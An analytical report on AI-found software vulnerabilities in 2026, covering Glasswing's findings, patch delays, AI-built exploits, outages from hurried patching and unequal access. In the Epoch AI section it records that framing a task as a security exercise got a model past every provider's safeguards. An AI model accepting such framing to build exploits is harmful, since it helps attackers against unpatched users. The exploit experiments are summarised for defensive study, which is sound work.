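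Duplicate reports also made extra work for maintainers, some of whom must have read about the same flaw more than once. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. In November Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals, and the dashboard now shows 3,225 direct reports.

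Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. In Anthropic's April test, though, professional testers had usually agreed with the model. Maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, so their ratings are the better guide to which flaws to fix first.

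VulnCheck searched the public records itself and traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026. This is a useful independent count of Anthropic's findings, but it leaves out most of what partners found in their own products. Mosk's estimate implies that Glasswing members made more than 442 extra disclosures in a single month. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that the flaws weren't very dangerous. It could equally mean that maintainers repaired them in time, since the records look the same whether attackers would never have found a flaw or would have found it a month later.

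### Two queues

Anthropic's figures show findings piling up in two places. The first is before maintainers are told about them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that about 6,000 candidate vulnerabilities had been reviewed in six months, or 1,000 a month, and said the company was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". By November, about 28,000 candidates had neither been through outside review nor been sent directly to a maintainer. At 1,000 a month, reviewing them would take more than two years, far longer than the head start lasted, even if Claude found nothing new.

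Maintainers have the other queue, with roughly 4,450 reports still open. At the pace of September and October, patching them would take about three and a half years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many reports were recent and some will never need a patch. But the maintainers' limits were already clear in May, when some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported.

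In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings from its strongest models to projects that sign up, without human review. This shortens the queue of findings waiting for review but lengthens the queue of reports waiting for maintainers. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

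The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program, signed up at the end of October and received 45 vulnerability reports in one email on 5 November. Anthropic rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. When VulnCheck looked a few days later, the maintainers had published 34 of the reports. Of those, they had judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were pending.

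Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. For the remaining finding, the recommended change would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

Anthropic says that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real, yet maintainers complain about them. The curl reports help to explain why. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a genuine problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Anthropic's rate also includes flaws that others have already reported and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Stenberg, who leads curl's development, considers the reports high in quality but thinks they use the word "vulnerability" far too readily, though curl had also recently become stricter about what counts as one.

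Even a correct report about a trivial bug takes time to handle. The curl team had to read long descriptions of problems that no user had encountered. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often someone had to write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this minor. A scan of a less thoroughly checked project would probably find more serious bugs, but that project might also have fewer people to deal with them.

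### Mozilla and other organisations that fix their own code

Mozilla had both the findings and the staff to act on them. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, against an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mythos Preview found 271 of them, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, meaning that a user might only have to visit a malicious page to be attacked. Outside researchers reported another 41. VPN Central's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April* attributes the other 111 to more Mythos Preview findings, other AI models and older methods such as fuzzing.

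The increase had begun before Mozilla shipped these fixes. Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* lists 61 patched vulnerabilities for February and 76 for March. A Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* credits Opus 4.6 with 22 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 148, about a twelfth of the 271 that Mythos later found. But Mozilla's engineers say they had also become much better at directing the models and filtering out false reports. In Anthropic's more controlled test on other open-source programs, Mythos Preview caused only about twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6.

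Mozilla also handles reports differently from a small volunteer project. Anthropic says it began the earlier search with Opus 4.6 by checking each crash before reporting it, until Mozilla told it to send everything in bulk instead. The unchecked reports were useful to Mozilla because it could sort them itself, though the same number would overwhelm a volunteer project.

Other companies' results fit this pattern. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, according to Anthropic, and several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. This evidence suggests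 that having staff who can change the code affects the number of repairs at least as much as having the newest model.

In Mosk's data, the Linux Foundation, the only open-source foundation among the 13 members, published 9.5 vulnerabilities a month from June to September, close to its long-run average of 8.9 before the launch. Over the same period Google went from 70 to 671 and Microsoft from about 100 to 592. One organisation is weak evidence, but the contrast is what we would expect if access helps most where the people who find flaws can also get them fixed.

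### Which figures deserve the most weight

Mosk's study is the best source for judging whether early access made a difference, because it alone compares organisations that had the model with others that didn't. Mozilla's figures are the second-best source. They have no comparison group, but they count repairs in a browser that people use, whereas most figures from the other partners count discoveries.

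Anthropic's dashboard covers open-source software more completely than its ledger does. Because Anthropic has an interest in how the numbers look, VulnCheck's independent count of CVEs and comparison of severity ratings are valuable, even though its headline figure of 217 fixes is too low. Curl is only one project, but its maintainers publicly judged every report in the batch, so their verdict is better evidence of what an unchecked report is worth than Anthropic's overall accuracy rate.

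The claim that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws is the weakest evidence. Anthropic hasn't published a list, and it didn't say in its announcement who judged the severity or how many of the flaws the partners had fixed. In open-source software, reviewers upheld the high or critical rating for 62.4% of the findings they checked. If the partners' flaws were also counted before review, and the same rate applied, about 6,200 would remain. That is still more than twice the roughly 2,800 extra disclosures that Mosk's estimate implies for the 13 members over six months. Some of the difference comes from partners outside Mosk's group and from private systems like Cloudflare's, where repairs may leave no public record. The rest may be flaws that partners have found but not yet fixed.

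## How long does a fix take to reach the systems people use?

A finished patch still has to go into a release, and the people who run the software have to test and install it. This can take from a few days to several years.

Firefox is among the quickest programs to get fixes to users. It downloads updates in the background, and the user only has to restart the browser. But fixes still have to wait for a release. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 security fixes that Mozilla shipped in February and March 2026. The median fix was released 19 days after it appeared in Firefox's public source code.

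Companies rarely update all their computers at once, because a bad patch could stop them all. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates in stages, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices, and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this fast. Servers that other systems depend on can't restart whenever a patch arrives, and flaws in business software generally stay unpatched for many weeks or months.

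Industrial equipment takes even longer to patch, since installing a patch may require stopping a production line or a pumping station. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 respondents by the security company TXOne Networks, which found that 15% of organisations patched such equipment monthly or more often. Most sectors patched it quarterly or less often, and 47% of respondents named downtime as a main obstacle. If a plant patches once a quarter, a new patch waits about 45 days on average and up to three months.

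Some equipment never gets the patch. Often only the manufacturer can change the software built into a medical device or household appliance, and manufacturers stop supporting old products. Public pressure can delay the end of support. Microsoft planned to end Windows 10 updates in October 2025 but has since extended them to October 2027, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

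These delays use up much of the head start. GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download about 143 days after Project Glasswing began. Software makers had to release a patch by about day 132 for a company on Autopatch to have it installed everywhere by then, and by about day 52 for a plant that patches quarterly. Anthropic's 135-day disclosure deadline is too late for both.

### Why a patch gives the flaw away

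A security fix may change only a few of a browser's millions of lines of code, so the change shows an attacker where to look. Mozilla tries to make these fixes harder to spot by describing them in its public code as ordinary improvements (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). This works only while few people have the skill and time to recognize the fixes.

For open-source software such as Firefox, the patch gap has two parts. The fix is first visible in the source code while users wait for the release, and then the release is available but not everyone has installed it. Windows has only the second part, because Microsoft keeps its source code private.

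In Anthropic's Firefox test, the models received the changed code but no description of the flaw. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have had an exploit 18 days before the patched version of Firefox came out. The test covered only the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, so an attacker would still have had to escape the browser's walled-off process.

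Keeping source code private slows this work but doesn't prevent it. For Windows, the models had only the compiled programs, which are much harder to read, along with standard analysis tools and Microsoft's short public notices. Mythos Preview could crash the machine using 18 of the 21 flaws, all within six hours. Its eight complete attacks cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and no other model completed one. All eight would have been ready before any device on Autopatch received the update. But each works only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user.

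Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those, and a complete attack for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Administrators use these ratings to decide which patches can wait. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings may need to change because they reflect what human researchers can do.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

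In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether an attacker could do the same with a model that anyone can download. The test, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools, and only the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then let it work alone for up to 48 hours per attempt.

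GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each, it built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would also have to pay for some of that preparation, but only once.

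No provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's own. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, which a criminal could also do.

Besides the published fixes, attacks on the newest versions needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Cornelißen says the model rediscovered in every attempt. So the experiment measured GLM-5.3's ability to find a zero-day as well as to learn from patches. Epoch AI reported the extra flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make future attacks through the patch gap harder, so the $1,000 price may not apply to later versions.

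The researchers spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, without success. They don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. The experiment covers one program and one model, and a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page and avoid detection. But it shows that exploiting a patch gap no longer requires an expert or access to a restricted model.

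Firefox's gap is also shorter than most. The researchers worry more about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

### How soon do attacks begin?

Attackers used to need weeks to exploit a flaw after its patch was released. WannaCry, a self-spreading extortion program, struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped it. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

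IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The figures come from Zero Day Clock, a website that matched 3,529 disclosed flaws with exploits.

The fall is probably real but smaller than these numbers suggest. If the website groups flaws by disclosure date, the 2018 average can include exploits that took up to eight years to appear, while the April 2026 average can include only those that appeared almost immediately. The newest averages would then always look short, and the 20-hour figure would rise as slower exploits appear. IAPS also describes the end point both as a working exploit and as confirmed exploitation, but an exploit can exist for months before anyone attacks with it, or may never be used.

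The average also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. By mid-November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). An administrator who takes a week to install a patch therefore usually avoids an attack through that flaw. But when attackers do target a flaw, they may now exploit it several days before that administrator installs the patch.

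### The cost of patching faster

The number of patches has also grown. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in September 2026 and more than 1,400 on a single day in October, which is more than it fixed in all of 2020, the previous record year (1,261). Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total above 5,100. A year earlier, the average was around 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with finding so many.

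Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so administrators don't install 1,400 separate patches. But an update that changes more code has more ways to break something and takes longer to test. In both October and November, Microsoft knew of attacks on just one of the flaws it was fixing. For nearly all the others, the update may have been the first clue attackers had.

Large patch releases also raise costs for attackers. Anthropic's Windows exploits cost about $750 per patch the model examined, including those where it failed. At that rate, working through all of October's fixes would cost about $1 million, so attackers would have to choose which ones to target. The cost would vary with the type of flaw.

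A series of outages in November drew attention to the risks of hurried patching. Researchers using AI had found serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and an alert in October led to urgent calls for updates. On 17 November, an internal network that the NSA uses for classified communications went down. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems, including at the NSA, to "not come back up". The NSA itself referred only to scheduled routine maintenance, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage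 of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The link is weaker for the other outages that month. Microsoft blamed its own partly on a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update. Officials told Congress that the outages were unrelated to one another and that they had no evidence of a cyberattack. They repeatedly mentioned patching as a cause. Several members of Congress specifically blamed the patching of flaws found by AI, but the officials did not, as Starks (2026) observes in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*.

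Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. These patches change components that other software depends on, so a mistake can spread widely. A patch to the programming language PHP, for example, changes code that every PHP program runs on.

Whether testing is worth the delay depends on the flaw. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of breaking a system if administrators install it immediately, and a 0.1% chance after a week of tests. Suppose also that a break-in would do 20 times as much harm as an outage. The week of tests is then worthwhile only if

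*chance of a break-in during that week < (1% − 0.1%) / 20 = 0.045%,*

or about one in 2,200. With these invented figures, testing first makes sense for most flaws, because attackers exploit few of them and reach only some of the machines affected. It makes no sense for a flaw that criminals are already using against similar organisations. Patching everything as fast as possible would therefore cause needless outages, but choosing well depends on predicting which flaws attackers will use. AI makes that harder, as Microsoft's mistaken ratings suggest.

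Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, accepted that faster patching might cause more outages but called the recent pace vital. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, wants companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect, according to *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026). Advance notice would help a bank or an airport prepare for interruptions, but it could also lengthen the patch gap if it contains enough detail to hint at the flaw and reaches too many people.

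### Ways to shorten the gap

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which gives attackers less time to exploit a bug after its fix becomes public but before the fix ships. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random time and goes into the next release, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. With a release every four weeks, the attacker has a working exploit for an average of about 12 days before the fix ships. With weekly releases, that falls to under two days.

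The gain is smaller in practice, because a public fix doesn't always go into the next release. Mozilla released the six Firefox versions in Epoch AI's experiment over about 40 days, or roughly one a week, and GLM-5.3 still found usable fixes that had not shipped. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend moving fixes from test versions to the finished product more quickly, as well as releasing more often.

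They also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would close the part of the gap before release, which their experiment exploited. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, where volunteers check one another's changes in public, and a fix that fewer people have seen is more likely to contain a mistake. It also gives no protection after release, when attackers can compare the old and new programs, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

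Another recommendation is to avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws they repair. But delaying a fix leaves its flaw unrepaired for longer, which is a poor choice if attackers may already know about it.

Once a fix is released, only faster installation can shorten the remaining delay. Automatic updates do this best because they don't rely on each user to act. Microsoft can also install some Windows patches without a restart. But a faulty automatic update reaches everyone quickly too. Updating in stages, as Autopatch does, limits that damage but leaves the last group of machines exposed for longer. These methods help little at a plant that can stop its machinery only four times a year.

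### A flaw that needed no patch

HAWK shows that a design is much easier to repair before anyone depends on it. HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software. Its designers had built it to withstand future quantum computers and proposed it as a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Mythos Preview had found it with one researcher in 60 hours, for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

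Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no machines to patch and nothing for an attacker to exploit once the flaw was published. If the US had already adopted HAWK, software makers would have had to replace it in every product that used it, and equipment that can't receive updates would have kept the weak signatures. The search cost about as much as Epoch AI's work on Firefox, but it removed the flaw completely within a day.

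## Who is left without access or help, and how much does that matter?

By September 2026, early-access programmes had reached a few thousand organisations, a small fraction of those that Anthropic thought would need the most advanced tools. A foreign bank without access may have a large security team and lack only the model, whereas a small water company might have nobody to use the model even if it got access.

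| Group | Main shortage | What a model alone would change |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer maintainers | Time, and money to pay for it | More findings, which they may be unable to repair |
| Hospitals | Staff, and chances to interrupt systems that run all day | Little, without someone to supervise it |
| Local governments | Money and security staff | Little for products they buy from others |
| Small water and power utilities | Money, staff and downtime | Little, until someone can act on the findings |
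| Makers of industrial control equipment | A way to change machines already installed | A lot for new products, less for old ones |
| Companies and governments outside the US and its allies | The restricted models | A lot, if they have engineers |

Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations". These organizations run critical systems or hold sensitive data, but they spend too little on security and compete with banks for the same few specialists. They have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and usually had better targets. Cheap AI attacks could quickly end that protection.

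The model is getting cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's original price. But a hospital still has to pay people to act on what the model finds.

More makers of industrial equipment have access than in April, because Anthropic's June expansion included hardware companies and suppliers to power and water systems. They can fix the software they sell, but operators still have to stop their machines to install the fixes. CSIS expects upgrades to old control systems to be expensive and require some custom work.

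### When protection spreads by itself

Many programs use the same libraries of ready-made code. When a maintainer fixes a flaw in a library, everyone who installs the new version is protected, including a hospital that has never heard of Project Glasswing.

After a library is repaired, the fix still has to reach every product that contains it, and companies often don't know which ones do. When a serious flaw in Log4j, a free library for recording a program's activity, became public in 2021, many companies had to search their systems to find where they used it. Users sometimes write their own patches for old versions of software that the makers no longer support, but other users may never hear about these patches.

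Many weaknesses exist in only one organization's systems. A hospital might have left a former employee's account active, or connected a scanner to a network that anyone in the building can reach. No software maker can fix these problems, because the software is working as designed. Someone with authority over the hospital's systems has to find the setting, check what depends on it and change it.

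Repairing one shared flaw takes far less labour than correcting a separate one at every organisation. Suppose a flaw in a software library takes 40 hours to repair and 10,000 hospitals install the update automatically. Those 40 hours protect all of them. If each hospital instead has its own faulty configuration that takes 40 hours to correct, the total is 400,000 hours, or about 200 people working for a year.

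Shared providers can handle some security problems that organisations would otherwise face alone. CSIS points out that small businesses that move their data to a large cloud provider get the same standard of defence there as big corporations, although their connection to the provider remains a weak point. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest putting AI into the tools of cloud companies and security contractors that already serve many customers.

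### What "Beyond Glasswing" asks for

Restricted access gives defenders time, but Ee and Kraprayoon argue that most trailing-edge organisations can't use that time without help. They want a government-backed effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. The effort would choose which defenders to help first, turn models into tools they can use, and deliver those tools.

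The official American definition of critical infrastructure is too broad for the first task, since it includes shopping malls. Ee and Kraprayoon would start with energy, water, transport and communications, and would consider how long each system takes to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes might be back in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. They would also prioritize products that many sectors share, such as the security devices that connect a company's network to the internet. The security firm Mandiant reported that the four most commonly exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in such devices.

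National laboratories could build the tools using "digital twins", simulated copies of control systems on which engineers can test an AI system without endangering a real plant. Operators would say what their sites need, and people would keep control of critical decisions until the tools had proved reliable. A programme for hospitals already works partly this way. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, is investing more than $40 million in UPGRADE, which brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff to automate finding and patching flaws. One team is building digital twins of whole hospitals.

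Delivering help would require people as well as software. Ee and Kraprayoon propose paying engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities, possibly through a national service programme.

The main difficulty with Ee and Kraprayoon's proposal is speed. They published it on 8 June, 81 days before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and they acknowledge that training skilled staff can take years. Such a programme could not have done much within the 2026 head start, so it is better understood as preparation for later models.

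### Proposals from IAPS and CSIS

In their IAPS memo, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt consider it disruptive and often unnecessary for hospitals and utilities to patch every flaw. They want laboratories, AI developers and operators to build systems that recommend other protections when patching isn't feasible, such as disconnecting a vulnerable device from the internet. They also want CISA to publish this kind of advice for the flaws in its catalogue, which lists those that attackers are known to have used.

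They also want federal agencies to try automated penetration testing on their own networks. If it works, CISA could offer it to local governments and infrastructure operators. The White House budget office would direct agencies to use AI to find and fix flaws in software the government owns.

CSIS puts more emphasis on law and money. It wants Congress to require, or at least strongly encourage, finding and fixing flaws, and to fund open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. A nonprofit could pool technical knowledge for open-source maintainers and provide continuing funding. The government would also set security requirements for the software it buys, to take effect six months after officials agree on them. These requirements could help other customers too, because companies often sell them the same products.

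CSIS urges every organisation to patch and strengthen its defences within months. The IAPS advice to prioritise which flaws to patch is more realistic for a hospital, because attackers exploit so few flaws that a small team gains more from fixing the likely targets than from trying to patch everything.

### What governments have begun

Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that, among other things, make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools. These can include the most capable models where appropriate.

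CISA itself got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, two months after the first partners, and still had no clear guidance from the White House a week later, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Yet Anthropic had briefed the agency before announcing Mythos Preview, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports.

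The order provides no new money, but it asks officials to check whether existing grant programmes have funds for applicants developing AI systems to detect vulnerabilities. A rural hospital that needs a second administrator would not fit that description.

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the order called for, opened in mid-July. It is meant to collect reports of flaws, remove duplicates, check which are real, and tell software makers and operators what to fix first. Two weeks after it opened, according to K&L Gates (2026), the government had not explained how companies could take part or how it would protect the information they sent.

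Experts interviewed in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) mostly doubted that the clearinghouse would improve the search for flaws, because they expected researchers to keep reporting directly to maintainers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said the university group that handles the reports lacked the funds for enough analysts, and warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor thought the private sector was already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard had all launched their own coordination projects.

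The experts were more hopeful about Gold Eagle's role in telling people which patches matter. Government intelligence about attackers could help a water company decide what to install first, or how to protect a machine it can't patch. But Krell, a critic quoted by CPO Magazine, says that "coordination does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" that fixes require. Even federal agencies sometimes miss their legal deadlines for repairing flaws that attackers are using.

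Small power companies have a more practical programme. The Department of Energy funds the American Public Power Association to assess local utilities' office computers, control systems and security practices (S&P Global, 2026). The assessments identify a utility's weaknesses, but the utility may still need money and staff to fix them.

In October Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's work with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA had no visible role in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). CISA, which Congress made responsible for helping infrastructure operators, has also lost staff and frozen many of its partnerships with them.

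OpenAI's $1 billion in subsidised access is about 25 times UPGRADE's announced budget. The two aren't equivalent, because OpenAI is giving away use of its own products and some training, while UPGRADE pays for tools designed for hospitals. Neither guarantees that a particular hospital will have someone available to install a fix.

### Which countries got Mythos Preview?

At first, the only governments with access were those of the US and Britain, according to Information Age. The roughly 50 other organisations with access were mainly American. Anthropic said on 16 April that British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Yet no British company confirmed that it had joined Glasswing until June, when the telecoms group BT did, according to Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen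 network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026).

The Indian payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs also asked for access to search their own systems for flaws, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). India was included in the June expansion, along with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and several European states. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which takes the list from the Financial Times, describes all of these countries as friendly to the United States. It doesn't say whether the three Indian companies were given access.

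The European Union waited longest for access among America's close partners. In April POLITICO contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's had begun talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported in May that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences with Anthropic's model. Thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice, while OpenAI offered the European Commission its own new model, according to IAPP.

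Anthropic invited ENISA in June, but the American export controls got in the way. ENISA was refused access while existing users such as Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos kept Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Outlook Business. The Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 only on 10 September (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), about two weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. ENISA already had a cyber model from OpenAI, but its access to Anthropic's came too late to give it a head start over people using GLM-5.3. ENISA also lacked the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

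This delay did less harm than it might seem. Europeans who use Windows or Firefox got the same fixes as Americans, and European companies could buy GPT-5.5 from late April. The harm was greatest for software that only Europeans maintain, such as a bank's internal systems, and for work that GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked.

The two-week shutdown in June showed that Washington could switch off models that foreign defenders relied on. Fortune (2026) reports that the shutdown led governments to look for AI of their own. They have few alternatives because the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

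Defenders in China had no prospect of access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic already barred Chinese-controlled companies, and in the spring it also turned down a think tank linked to the Chinese government, according to Nihon Wire's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Think Tank's Request for Access* (2026). Chinese companies had a comparable model by late August, and in October China's commerce ministry drafted export controls on Chinese AI, though neither was necessarily a response to Glasswing. The exclusion also affects people outside China, many of whom use routers and other equipment from Chinese makers that could not use Mythos Preview to search for flaws.

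### Do attackers move to the unprotected?

Critics of selective access worry that it makes everyone else a more attractive target. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a month on 1,000 similar organisations, and one attempt in five succeeds, so there are 20 break-ins a month. A programme protects half the organisations, cutting the success rate against them to one attempt in 20. If criminals keep choosing targets at random, break-ins fall to 12 or 13 a month. But if they learn to avoid the protected half, there are still 20 break-ins, all among the unprotected organisations, and the risk to each of those doubles.

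The claim that protecting some organisations diverts attacks to others assumes that criminals can tell who is protected and are equally happy with another victim. A spy who wants one ministry's documents won't attack a village council instead. The claim also assumes that attackers can make only a limited number of attempts. If AI lets them attack everyone at once, protecting one organisation doesn't divert attacks to another, although the unprotected are still in more danger. Where organisations inside and outside the programme use the same software, fixes from the programme protect both.

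*The Rich Have Cyber Bodyguards* (Blakeley, 2026) makes the broader complaint that it is unfair for governments and corporations to spend billions defending themselves while criminals use AI to defraud pensioners. Wider access to Mythos would do little to stop most such fraud, because scammers can persuade people to send money without exploiting a software flaw. Blakeley's other example is more relevant. Several British local councils went offline as a precaution after critical flaws were found in their systems, which kept attackers out but also cut off public services.

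The opposing worry is that broad access gives attackers better tools sooner. How serious this is depends on why a group is unprotected. A foreign bank with good engineers can start repairing its systems as soon as it gets a model, so it may gain more than it loses from a wide release. A hospital with no spare staff gets little from the same release, while anyone planning to attack it may get a better tool. A contractor who finds and fixes the problems would help the hospital more than access to a model.

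The risk that wider access will help attackers also shrinks as similar models spread. In April, withholding Mythos Preview from a small utility's security contractor helped keep a rare capability from spreading. Since late August, attackers have been able to download a similarly capable model, so withholding one from the contractor mostly hurts the utility. The argument for restricting access now applies mainly to newer models that are clearly better than anything attackers can download.

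## Have attackers gained from AI before the fixes arrived?

AI could increase the number of flaws people disclose, the number attackers exploit, or the harm attacks cause, and any one of these can rise without the others. The quality of the 2026 evidence is good for disclosure, fair for exploitation and poor for harm.

By 13 November VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI.

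The 1,363 flaws that VulnCheck lists as exploited make up about 1.4% of the 2026 total, a share that it says has been stable. The total has doubled since 2025, so if the share was also 1.4% that year, attackers exploited about 670 of that year's flaws, roughly half as many as in 2026 so far. The 670 is an inference, but Google's counts also show an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google knew of 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Google's 2026 count is far lower than VulnCheck's, but its monthly rate rose by two-thirds.

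The 1.4% figure deserves some caution. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by disclosed ones, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of disclosures even if software is no worse. It also counted only 674 newly listed exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026. Either exploitation surged in the autumn, after GLM-5.3's weights came out, or VulnCheck used different counting rules to reach its total of 1,363.

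Google found that the increase came mainly from flaws with existing patches, not from zero-days. Its analyst Kelli Vanderlee thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and public notices than to search for new flaws. Many victims had time to install the fix, since the median flaw that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026 had been public for 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

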